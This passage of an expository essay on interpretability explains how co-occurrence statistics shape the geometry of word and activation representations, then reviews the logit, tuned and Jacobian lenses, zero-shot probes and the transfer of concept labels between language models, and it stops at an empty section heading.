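The argument for twelve months is the same. If co-occurrence depends only on the interval between two months, we can move every month one place along the calendar without changing the matrix. Its eigenvectors are then waves that repeat a whole number of times per year. Nearly all of them come in pairs, a cosine and a sine with the same eigenvalue, so month number m has the coordinates

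$$\Big(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\ a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\ a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\ a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\ \dots\Big)$$

The first pair traces a circle of radius $a_1$. The second goes around twice a year and adds a ripple of size $a_2$, and later pairs add finer ripples.

In Wikipedia, the entries for pairs of months fall roughly exponentially as the interval grows. For this kind of decline, and a large number of evenly spaced points, the 2026 paper by Karkada and colleagues derives

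$$a_n \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (\pi n \sigma)^2}}$$

where σ is the distance, in half-years, over which co-occurrence falls by a factor of about 2.7. If σ is 1, the second wave is 0.52 times as large as the first and the third is 0.35 times as large. A plot of the two largest coordinates therefore shows a plain circle, and the ripples appear only when we add more dimensions.

Historical years have a beginning and an end, so their waves don't have to finish at the value where they started. The slowest wave moves in one direction across the whole period, and the next one moves away from its starting value and returns to it. Plotted against each other, the two waves trace an open curve shaped like a horseshoe.

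This may also explain why linear probes can read dates and places from activations. A probe for the year should give a value that rises in a straight line, which a weighted sum of waves can approximate well. For a one-dimensional family such as time, Karkada and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probe's squared error, and this limit roughly halves when the number of waves doubles.

### Why the same matrix gives analogies

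Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female. They assume that each attribute independently multiplies the probability that two words appear together, so the effects add in the logarithm, which $M^\star$ approximates. Suppose that a pair's entry gains 0.6 if the words match in royalty and loses 0.6 if they differ, and that it gains or loses 0.3 for gender in the same way. The entry for "king" and "queen" is then 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and the entry for "king" and "woman" is −0.6 − 0.3 = −0.9. The two leading eigenvectors correspond to royalty and gender, and they put "king" at (0.77, −0.55), "man" at (−0.77, −0.55), "woman" at (−0.77, 0.55) and "queen" at (0.77, 0.55). King − man + woman is therefore exactly the vector for "queen". The theory leaves out words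 with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that form a hierarchy, such as "animal" and "mammal".

### Comparing the predictions with real vectors

Karkada and colleagues compared their predicted curves with embeddings for the 25,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia and with activations from Gemma 2 2B. They gave Gemma prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the activation at the last token. In both cases, the months formed a rippled circle and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve. For the word embeddings, the theory correctly predicted the waves' frequencies and relative sizes, but usually not their absolute sizes.

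The match with the word embeddings is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers calculated these embeddings from the eigenvectors of the measured matrix instead of training them. The comparison therefore tests whether real counts are close to the idealised ones, which depend only on the interval, but it assumes the step from counts to vectors. The match with Gemma is more informative because Gemma's training didn't involve this matrix, though the comparison relies mainly on plots.

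Some mismatches have clear causes. "May" is also a verb, which distorts its position in the word embeddings, so the researchers left it out when they computed the main directions of variation. The curve for years has kinks around the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. In Gemma, years with the same final digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, have similar activations because the tokenizer splits years into single digits.

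They also studied the 48 contiguous US states, which are too irregularly spaced for the formulas, so they assumed that co-occurrence falls exponentially with distance on the map, picked the two constants by eye and computed the eigenvectors numerically. The largest predicted patterns vary slowly across the country, and similar patterns appeared in the word embeddings, in Gemma and in a related model that turns whole sentences into vectors. But Gemma's largest pattern, which no one would have predicted from a map alone, separated the states whose names take two tokens, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest. The researchers left it out of the comparison because it reflects how Gemma splits text into tokens.

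### Removing every pair of months

Karkada and colleagues also tested what would happen if no two months appeared in the same sentence. They imitated this by setting the entry for every pair of months to 0, the value for unrelated words, and then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors for the whole vocabulary. The months, again leaving out May, still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their vectors nearly matched the original entries.

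The reason is that many other words depend on the time of year. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Suppose we take "December", "January" and ten winter words, and set every entry to 1, including each word's entry with itself, except the entry for "December" and "January", which we set to 0. If each word's vector is a single number, giving every word the number 1 reproduces 65 of the 66 pairs. The best solution lowers the dot product of "December" and "January" only slightly, to 0.86. A second dimension lowers it to 0.36, so the effect relies on having far fewer dimensions than words.

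Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months. As expected, the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not restore it, because they have no season. Chiang and colleagues found something similar for analogies in 2020. "King" and "queen" kept their positions even after the researchers removed every sentence that contained both words of such a pair.

This result makes the theory more convincing as an account of language models, because the circle doesn't depend on one kind of sentence. After the deletion, the co-occurrence counts among the twelve month names are all zero, so we would have predicted no circle if we had used only those counts. To predict the right shape, we also have to count how often the words in the family co-occur with the rest of the vocabulary.

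### Months, chords and stars

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the theory to other symmetries. A symmetry here is a way of rearranging the words that leaves their co-occurrence counts unchanged, such as replacing each month with the next. They prove that the symmetry determines which patterns can appear in the word vectors, and the co-occurrence counts determine how large each pattern is.

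To measure how well a prediction fits, they rotate it onto the real vectors and average the cosine between each word's predicted and real positions. For comparison, they repeat this after shuffling the labels.

| Family | Source of the vectors | Cosine | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | Wikipedia text | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Chords | Bach chorales | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Chords | ChordBERT activations | 0.91 | 0.29 |
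| Stars and constellations | Four astronomy books | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Stars and constellations | Mistral Large 2 activations | 0.92 | 0.12 |

The score of 0.96 for the months covers the first four dimensions. The researchers counted "may" only when it occurred next to a number or another month, which was 16% of cases. Counting every "may" would have lowered the score to 0.90. As in the earlier work, the "real" vectors in the three text-based tests are eigenvectors of the measured matrix. The prediction for months comes from the same matrix, after averaging the entries for all pairs of months with the same interval. The high score therefore shows that the averaging changes little, so the month counts are nearly symmetrical. Perfect symmetry would make the first two eigenvalues equal, but they are 2.17 and 1.59.

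For music, Storan and colleagues used the 24 major and minor triads (three-note chords). A piece can be changed by moving every note up by the same amount, or by turning the intervals upside down, which exchanges major and minor chords. If neither change affects which chords appear together, the major chords should form one circle and the minor chords another of the same size, in the same plane. The symmetry allows several such planes, with the chords in different orders. In 371 Bach chorales, the chords in the largest plane follow the circle of fifths, where C is next to G, seven semitones away, rather than C sharp. This order depends on Bach's habits rather than on the symmetry, just as whether the square dominated for the seasons depended on the counts.

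The score of 0.98 is for this plane alone, and the next two planes scored 0.94 and 0.80. A harder test used one set of chorales to predict the vectors from another set, which the researchers had held back. Averaging by symmetry gave a cosine of 0.89 from 12 chorales, while matching that with raw counts took about 50. The vectors in this test still came from counts, not from a trained network.

Storan and colleagues tested their prediction on ChordBERT, a small trained transformer for chord sequences, but they estimated the similarities for that prediction from ChordBERT's own activations instead of from the chorales. They also chose the third layer because its main directions fitted the expected pattern well. The score of 0.91 shows that the activations have the symmetry, but not that anyone could have predicted them from chord counts.

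Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) found that large language models represent 188 stars, constellations and other sky objects on a sphere. Storan and colleagues reasoned that if the similarity of two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the sphere should be accompanied by finer patterns, as the circle of months is by ripples. They calculated these patterns from the objects' true positions. In Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, the first set of patterns after the sphere matched the prediction with a cosine of 0.73, compared with 0.17 when the objects were shuffled. Five of the seven models they examined had the patterns in the expected order, but in GPT-OSS-120B they were weak and scrambled. This is the paper's best evidence that symmetry can predict something new about a language model's activations, but the prediction came from the objects' positions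 in the sky, not from text.

The test on text is much weaker. The researchers started with 24 old astronomy books and kept the four in which objects close together in the sky tended to appear close together in the text. Selecting the books this way made it almost certain that they would find some trace of the sphere, yet the score was only 0.55. In the 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia that they used for the months, the correlation between closeness in the sky and co-occurrence was 0.01. From simulations, they estimate that matching Mistral's score would take 32 to 64 times as much text like the four books, and they consider it plausible that Mistral was trained on that much. The test also can't rule out that Mistral learned the positions from tables of coordinates.

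### What the theory leaves to the researcher

Someone has to choose the family of words and guess its symmetry. This is easy for months because of the calendar, and music theory suggested the symmetry for chords. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that many families of words will have no such symmetry. Researchers can still compute eigenvectors without it, as Karkada and colleagues did for the US states, but they still have to decide which words belong together. The alternative is to take the leading eigenvectors for the whole vocabulary and see which words have high values on each. In the 2025 work on word2vec, these eigenvectors corresponded to recognisable topics, but the researchers identified the topics by reading the words, so the labels are post hoc even though they come from text.

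All the cosines in the table also depend on rotating the prediction onto vectors that the researchers already had. The rotation alone doesn't produce the match, because the shuffled labels were also rotated to fit and scored much lower. But without those vectors, the theory predicts only that January is next to February on a circle, not where either month is in the space.

Finally, the proofs cover word embeddings, not transformers, whose activations depend on the surrounding text. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma the single word "May", its activation didn't fit the circle at any layer. When they put the word in a sentence about months, the distortion faded from layer to layer. Their theory can't explain this correction. They suggest that pair counts still shape the result because, according to earlier studies, language models learn these counts before more complicated patterns.

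Nonlinear networks may also arrange the same concepts differently from linear ones. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) compares linear autoencoders with nonlinear ones that replace negative numbers with zero, using artificial data with correlations like those between months. With two or three dimensions, both kinds arranged the features similarly. With more dimensions, such as eight, the nonlinear autoencoders began to use superposition and the arrangements differed.

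## Can the model's own vocabulary tell us what a direction means?

The unembedding might show where "January" lies in a particular network's activation space, because each row of the unembedding already belongs to a known token. We can't find that location from co-occurrence statistics.

### Reading a vector at the last layer

Suppose a vocabulary has only the tokens "hot", "cold" and "the", and we want to know what the vector (0.6, 0.8) means at the last layer. Adding it to the last activation changes each token's score by the product of the vector and the token's row:

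| Token | Row | Change in score after adding (0.6, 0.8) | Change in score after adding (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1 |
| cold | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | 1 |
| the | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 1 |

The vector makes "hot" about six times as likely relative to "cold", and 3.3 times as likely relative to "the". All three scores rise, but the probabilities depend only on the differences between them. If the tokens were equally likely to begin with, the probability of "the" would fall from 33% to 21%. The vector (0, 1) raises every score equally, so it doesn't change the probabilities.

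We worked out this meaning before adding the vector to any activation, so the assignment is a priori. But it could hardly turn out to be false, because it just repeats the last step of the model's calculation. It also doesn't depend on a choice of inner product.

But this reading shows only the vector's effect on the next word. For the dictionary entry that responded to bidding but promoted "war", it would have shown "war" and nothing about auctions.

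### The logit lens

The residual stream is a running total, so the last activation is the sum of an earlier activation and everything the later layers add. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, use this to relate any layer to the final scores. If $F_k$ is the vector that layer k adds and $W_U$ is the unembedding, then

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell} F_k\Big)$$

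The logit lens, a technique from 2020, leaves out the sum and computes $W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$. The resulting scores, called logits, are the prediction the model would make if the later layers added nothing.

In GPT-2, these predictions approach the final one fairly steadily from layer to layer. The method works much less well on some other models. On GPT-Neo it failed to extract useful information, and keeping the model's last layer in the calculation only partly solved the problem. On BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the input token.

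The logit lens also favours some tokens systematically. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B over many texts and measured how far these average probabilities were from the average of the model's final predictions. For most layers the difference was 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the small model Pythia 160M differs from the much larger Pythia 12B by only 0.0068 bits.

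One cause is that the vectors the later layers add may not average to zero. Suppose the later layers of our three-token model always add (−3, 0). An activation of (2, 1) in the middle of the network then becomes (−1, 1) at the end. The logit lens gives "hot" a score of 5 and "cold" a score of −1, but the final scores are −1 and 2, so the model outputs "cold".

Layers may also use different coordinates for the same information. Belrose and colleagues found that the way activations spread out in Pythia 12B changes gradually from layer to layer, and often sharply at the last one. A few coordinates have very large values in some layers but not in others, which makes the mismatch worse.

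### Training a correction

The tuned lens corrects both problems by giving each layer its own matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

In the last example, $b_\ell$ would be (−3, 0) and $A_\ell$ would change nothing. Training adjusts both until the lens's predictions match the model's final ones as closely as possible. This requires ordinary text but no labels, because the model's final predictions serve as the targets.

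Belrose and colleagues tested the method on models with up to 20 billion parameters. It predicted the next token much better than the logit lens did, with much less bias. A correction trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by training LLaMA further. So researchers may not need to train a new correction for each fine-tuned version of a model.

But a lens can predict the model's output well without describing the activation well. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares several lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt required the model to work out "Mars" before it could answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, which crowded out "Mars". The logit lens showed "Mars", but only in later layers.

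In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix changed almost nothing, and the tuned lens outperformed the logit lens because of $b_\ell$, a vector that is the same for every input. This vector can improve the average prediction by making common words more likely, but it contains no information about any particular activation.

### Does "France" give the France direction?

Saurez and colleagues propose taking labels from the model's input instead. They claim that the activation a token produces when the model reads it points in the direction of the token's meaning, and they call this the "self-reference property". If so, the activation for "France" would give us the France direction, which we could use to recognise "the country of the Eiffel Tower" as France without labelled examples.

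They derive this from their theorem about linear readouts, but the derivation has a gap. It shows only that

$$h_{\text{France}} = \lambda\, d_{\text{France}} + \eta$$

where $d_{\text{France}}$ is the direction for France and η is everything else in the activation. The activation points along $d_{\text{France}}$ only if η is small, which the proof assumes for tokens with one dominant meaning. Yet the token "France" is also a noun, a capitalised word, a country and a place in Europe, and the model may need to represent all of that.

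Their zero-shot probe removes part of η by subtracting the average activation of all the candidate classes. For K classes with the activations $h_1, \dots, h_K$, the direction for class k is

$$\hat d_k = \frac{h_k - \bar h}{\lVert h_k - \bar h\rVert}, \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} h_j$$

Suppose the candidates are France at (10, 2, 0), Japan at (10, −1, 1) and Kenya at (10, −1, −1). Before centring, the cosine between France and Japan is 0.95, because both have a large first coordinate, which might represent being a country. The average is (10, 0, 0). Subtracting it from each candidate and scaling the results to length one gives (0, 1, 0) for France, (0, −0.71, 0.71) for Japan and (0, −0.71, −0.71) for Kenya. If "the country of the Eiffel Tower" has the activation (7, 1, 0.5), its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.35 and −1.06, so the probe picks France.

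But the direction depends on the other candidates. If the second coordinate represents being in Europe, then the "France" direction in this example is actually a Europe direction, and "the country of the Colosseum" would also be identified as France. Adding Italy to the candidates might fix this, but we would have to know in advance that Italy is a possible answer. We usually don't know which candidates to include for an unfamiliar vector.

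### How well the zero-shot probe works

Saurez and colleagues tested the property on the outputs of individual attention heads. For each head, they checked whether the tokens naming the classes were more similar on average to examples of their own class than to those of other classes. In LLaMA3-8B, this was true of 91.5% of heads for countries, 97.6% for animals, 86.0% for cartoon characters and 89.6% for emotions.

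These percentages show that the tokens carry information about their classes, since only about half the heads would pass by chance. But a head passes even if its two average cosines differ only slightly, such as 0.90 and 0.89, so the percentages don't show that a token's activation consists mainly of its class direction.

The probe's accuracy is a stricter test. For comparison, the researchers also had the model choose the class name to which it assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the prompt.

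| Task | Classes | Guessing | Probe, LLaMA3-8B | Most likely class name, LLaMA3-8B | Probe, GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 6 | 16.7% | 89.1% | 94.0% | 88.1% |
| Animals | 6 | 16.7% | 84.2% | 99.7% | 25.4% |
| Countries | 5 | 20.0% | 83.0% | 79.5% | 37.6% |
| Companies | 4 | 25.0% | 80.3% | 88.5% | 29.1% |
| Authors | 6 | 16.7% | 63.0% | 68.8% | 20.1% |
| Fruits | 4 | 25.0% | 59.4% | 49.0% | 33.9% |
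| Cartoon characters | 6 | 16.7% | 54.5% | 42.0% | 20.8% |
| Emotions | 6 | 16.7% | 52.4% | 68.4% | 17.4% |

The probe does far better than guessing on every task in LLaMA3-8B, which is impressive for a method that uses only the class names. However, each score is for the head that did best on that task, and finding that head requires labelled examples, so the whole procedure isn't really zero-shot. In GPT-2 small, even the best head does little better than guessing on emotions. Its high score for languages is less surprising, because Russian, Hindi and Mandarin each have their own script.

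The classes in the countries task may be continents, although the Eiffel Tower example suggests that they are countries. The task has five classes of 39 examples each, or 195 in total, and the description of the data mentions all the world's countries grouped by continent. If the classes are continents, the test shows that "Europe" helps to identify European countries, which is easier than identifying France.

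Words with two meanings raise another problem. "Apple" was a class in both the fruit task and the company task. When Saurez and colleagues combined the two tasks, a single "Apple" class gave 69% accuracy, and separate classes for "Fruit apple" and "Company Apple" gave 65.7%. They conclude that both meanings are present in the token's activation. If so, the activation for "Apple" mixes two directions, and we need more information to separate them.

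### Words the model might say later

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026, uses the whole vocabulary as its list of candidates. Like the tuned lens, it has one matrix per layer, but the researchers obtain the matrix by measuring how the last layer responds to small changes in an earlier one:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

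Here t is the position of the change and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in a thousand sample texts. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the unembedding $W_U$ gives every token a direction at layer ℓ, which is its row of $W_U J_\ell$. If $J_\ell$ left every vector unchanged, these directions would be the ones the logit lens uses.

In the three-token model, suppose that the later layers swap the two coordinates. For a vector from before the swap, the row for "hot" changes from (2, 1) to (1, 2), the row for "cold" from (−1, 1) to (1, −1), and the row for "the" from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The vector (0, 1) then gives "hot" a score of 2, "cold" −1 and "the" 0, so it promotes "hot". The logit lens, which uses the original rows, would give all three tokens a score of 1 and so would not show that the vector promotes "hot".

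Averaging over many texts separates a vector's general tendency to make the model output a word from its effect in any one sentence. But if a vector raises a word's score in half of the texts and lowers it equally in the other half, the average is zero, and the lens misses an effect that is strong in every text.

Building $J_\ell$ requires running the model, so the labels don't come from the weights alone. But the sample texts can be unlabeled, and ten are enough for this lens to beat the other two at finding intermediate steps such as "Mars". With $J_\ell$, a researcher can list the words that an unfamiliar vector from that layer should promote before observing when the vector occurs or what it does.

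The tuned lens was the best of the three at predicting the next token, and the Jacobian lens was the worst. But when Gurnee and colleagues looked for known intermediate steps in six kinds of prompt, the Jacobian lens found them most reliably, followed by the logit lens and then the tuned lens.

### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

To test whether Claude uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues took the directions for two words, measured how much of each an activation contained, and swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

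One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

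The model seems to use "spider" before it has worked out the answer, "8". The researchers compared swapping the intermediate step with swapping the answers directly, and the intermediate swap worked about 17% earlier in the network. If it worked only because the "spider" direction contains some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect in the same layers.

Another experiment tested whether a direction keeps its meaning across different questions. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with the strength doubled. They worked best for countries and badly for numbers. Most failures occurred where the activation contained little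 of the original word's direction.

A word direction can also be correct for some uses of a concept and wrong for others. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish followed by a question, and the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one at the question's tokens. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. Someone who chose this direction by its label to make the model write in French would not get that result.

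Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, compares these representations to the part of brain activity that people can describe and use for deliberate reasoning. The comparison is about what the representations do, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. They experimented only on Claude models, whose weights are not public. But they have released their code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on an open model.

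### What the word directions leave out

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so some combination of word directions can usually reproduce any activation exactly, but this doesn't mean that the words explain everything in it. For example, in two dimensions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) can reproduce any point, whatever words we attach to them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore count only the part of an activation that a few word directions, usually no more than 25, can reproduce without negative amounts.

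By this measure, word directions never account for more than 10% of the variation in activations. To find out whether this small part matters, the researchers obtained concept vectors by averaging activations instead of using the lens. They split each vector into a part made of word directions and a remainder, then used each part for swaps. In one test, they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. A swap succeeded if the new word was among the five most likely answers. In the other test, they asked questions with an unstated intermediate step, and a swap succeeded if the model's top answer changed to the expected one.

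| What the researchers swapped | Naming something in a category | Questions with an intermediate step |
|---|---|---|
| Word directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept vector made of word directions | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |

The part made of word directions accounted for only 6 to 7% of a typical concept vector's variance in the first test and roughly 10 to 15% in the second. The remainder was far larger but had much less effect, and much of that effect also depended on word directions. When the researchers prevented the relevant word directions from changing in response to the remainder, its success rate in the second test fell from 28% to 6%.

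Both tests favour word directions, because a word-like format should help most with naming a concept and passing it from one step of reasoning to the next. The rest of the activation is important for other tasks. The researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell almost to zero, but the model answered multiple-choice questions and classified sentiment about as well as before. Sparse autoencoder entries that don't align with word directions mostly concern syntax and other low-level bookkeeping, which the lens can't label.

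The lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers lack concepts the model could put into words or whether the average in $J_\ell$ fails to detect them. Even in the middle layers, some of the top words make no sense to the researchers.

The lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to write, so "blackmail" shows up only as "black". To try to fix this, the researchers had Claude write short passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words, then averaged the activations at the end of the passages. This recovers "blackmail", but someone has to choose the words in advance, and the passages serve as labelled examples. The method also sometimes jumps ahead to the model's answer, as the tuned lens does.

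Finally, a list of words doesn't show how the concepts are related. The lens might give us "clever", "doctor" and "lawyer" whether the doctor or the lawyer was the clever one.

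## What still prevents us from stating an activation's meaning in advance?

With the Jacobian lens, a researcher can list the words that an unfamiliar vector should promote before observing when the vector occurs. But word directions never account for more than a tenth of the variation in activations. The argument that we can't do much better has four premises:

1. Training from a different random start can rotate the whole activation space. A theory of the training text can therefore predict a shape, but not which vector carries which meaning.
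2. Nobody has a theory that specifies which features a given model will represent linearly, or at which layer.
3. Current predictions start from a human list of concepts, so they miss features that have no name.
4. What a vector means depends on what the later layers do with it.

We can state the meaning of some vectors before observing their activations or effects. In the three-token model, for example, we could work out from the unembedding that (0.6, 0.8) promoted "hot". For most vectors in the middle layers of an unfamiliar model, we generally can't do this today. Whether this limit is permanent depends on the argument's premises, some of which are much stronger than others.

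### Every orientation is equally likely

A rotated copy of a network behaves identically to the original, and a simple example shows how training could produce such a copy. Suppose each training step simultaneously adds half of an activation h to an unembedding row u, and half of u to h. Starting from h = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), one step gives (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). If we rotate the start by a quarter turn, to (0, 1) and (−1, 0), one step gives (−0.5, 1) and (−1, 0.5), which are the earlier results rotated by a quarter turn. The same holds for every later step, so a rotated start leads to a rotated network.

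Training programs usually draw the starting weights at random, with no preferred direction, so each rotated start is as likely as the original, and so is each rotated result. Adam and normalisation factors that differ between coordinates partly break this symmetry, but neither would help anyone locate "January". There is no fact about where "January" will be until the program draws the starting weights. After that, one could find out by repeating the training, but this amounts to building the model.

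This is the strongest of the four premises, but it doesn't apply to models that share starting weights. Vicuna 13B, for example, was fine-tuned from the weights of LLaMA 13B, which may be why the tuned lens for LLaMA 13B also worked on it.

### Carrying labels from one model to another

The best reply to the rotation argument is that models may differ only in orientation. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models trained on different data converge on a shared representation of the world. If a new model arranges its concepts in the same shape as one we have already studied, a few known vectors in the new model should be enough to locate the rest.

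Suppose a well-studied model has "dog" at (1, 0) and "puppy" at (0.8, 0.6), and a new model has "dog" at (0, 1). A quarter turn takes the first "dog" to the second, so "puppy" should be at (−0.6, 0.8) in the new model. One word is enough to determine the rotation in two dimensions, if we ignore mirror images. But a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has over eight million independent angles, and determining them all takes thousands of words.

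In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested this with the word directions from the Jacobian lens. For each of 23 language models from five families, they tabulated the cosines between the directions for 1,456 words, then measured how well the tables agreed. On a scale where 1 means that the tables are proportional and 0 is the expected score for unrelated tables, models from different families scored 0.78 in late layers. The score was 0.64 for the rows of the unembeddings alone and 0.002 with the words shuffled. Removing what word co-occurrence and GloVe vectors could predict lowered the 0.78 only to 0.72, so the models share more than simple text statistics.

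They then fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to carry over the directions for 300 other words. A correct direction for "dog" should raise the score of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor", so they added each rotated direction to the receiving model and recorded how the scores of 2,499 other words changed. They compared these changes with those produced by the receiving model's own direction for the same word. Across 56 pairings, the rank correlation was 0.78 at middle depth and 0.72 in late layers. An unrestricted linear map, which can also stretch the space, reached 0.85 and 0.78. A rotation fitted to shuffled words had no predictive value.

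The method also works between text and images, though less precisely. The researchers took the step from "dog" to "elephant" in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, and rotated it into Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about pictures. When they added the step to the left half of a picture with a dog on each side, Qwen3-VL-2B's answers described an elephant on the left and a dog on the right. Across four source models and 24 pairs of objects, its answers named the new object in the altered half 92% of the time.

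Image classifiers that had never processed text were a harder test. Rotated word directions raised the odds of the intended class about twentyfold, but in log-odds this was only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction. Two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes. The intended class gained more than any related class in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance, so the transferred label identified the general category much more reliably than the particular class.

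A good fit between two models can be meaningless if the map is too flexible. As Yao and colleagues point out, if there are no more inputs than dimensions, an invertible linear map can usually match any two sets of activations exactly. Testing on held-out words and allowing only rotations both protect against this. Murphy and Brostow did both, but they can only conjecture why a rotation works so well.

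### Labels for a whole dictionary

In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) transferred labels unrelated to the new model's vocabulary. Their "atlas" was a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 labelled entries. They ran the same 500,000 texts through Gemma and a new model, and recorded the highest value that each atlas entry and each coordinate of the new model reached on each text. They then computed the rotation that best aligned the two sets of values. With it, they could calculate the vector in GPT-2, Qwen, Ministral or Llama that matched a chosen atlas entry, such as "chess".

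To measure the errors, they translated 100 entries and used each vector to rank 500,000 new texts. A text that activated the original entry ranked above one that did not between 81% and 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But only about 5% of the texts activated a typical entry, so even a few per cent of false alarms can outnumber the correct results. Average precision is a stricter measure. For each text that activated the entry, it takes the share of texts ranked at or above that point that also did, then averages these shares. It was between 0.36 and 0.49, so on average more than half of the texts ranked that high had not activated the entry.

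Another test gave a much higher score. Puri and colleagues chose 454 units in one Llama layer, wrote sentences to match each unit's existing description, ran the sentences through Gemma and translated the result into Llama. The right unit nearly always ranked first, with an average reciprocal rank of 0.97 (1 is perfect, and second place counts as ½). However, they had kept only units whose descriptions proved reliable. Their score for guessing, 0.015, is also what one would expect if the ranking included only those 454 units, rather than all of the more than 13,000 in the layer.

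Steering with translated vectors worked, but unevenly. If 20% of a model's answers mention a concept without steering and 60% mention it with steering, then steering has achieved half of the possible improvement. By this measure, the translated vectors achieved 24% of the possible improvement in GPT-2, 55% in the best single Llama layer, and 85% when applied to several Llama layers at once.

Some labels transfer much better than others. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that transferred steering vectors made a model answer in some languages but not in others, and tended to work better for more frequent languages. Vectors for following instructions about format transferred less well. The paper also reports that structural features, which were active on every variant of a prompt, transferred more consistently than semantic features, which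 were active on only some. The semantic features included both the best and the worst results. This is a problem for anyone relying on a transferred label, because semantic features are usually the ones we want to know about.

### Is a transferred label a priori?

By the strict definition, the atlas labels are not a priori, because Puri and colleagues observed the new model's activations on half a million texts. They didn't label any of those texts by hand, but Gemma's labelled entries in effect provided the labels. Their method efficiently assigns post hoc labels in bulk.

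Murphy and Brostow come closer to stating a meaning in advance. They fitted the rotation without using the new model's direction for a held-out word, so they made their prediction about that direction before observing it. But they needed the directions of thousands of other words in the same model, which they obtained by running it on sample texts. This kind of transfer can therefore be a priori for one vector without being a priori for the whole model.

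The researchers could check the result because the held-out words all had their own tokens in the new model. For the same reason, they could have obtained each word's direction from the new model's lens without any transfer. The method would be more useful for a concept with no token of its own, such as "blackmail" in models that split it into several tokens, but the main tests covered only single-token words.

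### Which features, and at which layer?

The second premise, that nobody can say which features will be linear, is currently true. Lee, Canby and colleagues list it as an open problem, since we can't explain why some combinations of model, layer, feature and dataset are linear and others are not. Statistical tests don't solve this. In one study they describe, embeddings matched attributes such as age and occupation better than they matched shuffled labels. This is evidence for the attributes tested, but it doesn't tell us what to expect of others. In 2025, Skean and colleagues offered an explanation for why middle layers often provide better representations than the last layer, but not for why those representations should be linear.

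But this premise only limits how often predictions will succeed, and researchers can still make them. If a researcher predicts from pair counts that OLMo-7B has a linear map for some relation, and the test fails, the prediction was still definite and made before the test. Researchers also wouldn't have to guess blindly, because the counts are a rough guide to relations between frequent words, and the rules of Othello could have suggested "mine" and "yours".

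The lack of a theory about layers may matter less for transferring labels. Puri and colleagues found that translated concepts detected the right texts about equally well at five depths in Llama, from layer 3 to layer 30. Steering was much more sensitive, with the score rising from 27% at layer 3 to 55% at layer 30. (The detection tests used the MLPs and the steering tests used the residual stream, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.)

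### Features that nobody has named

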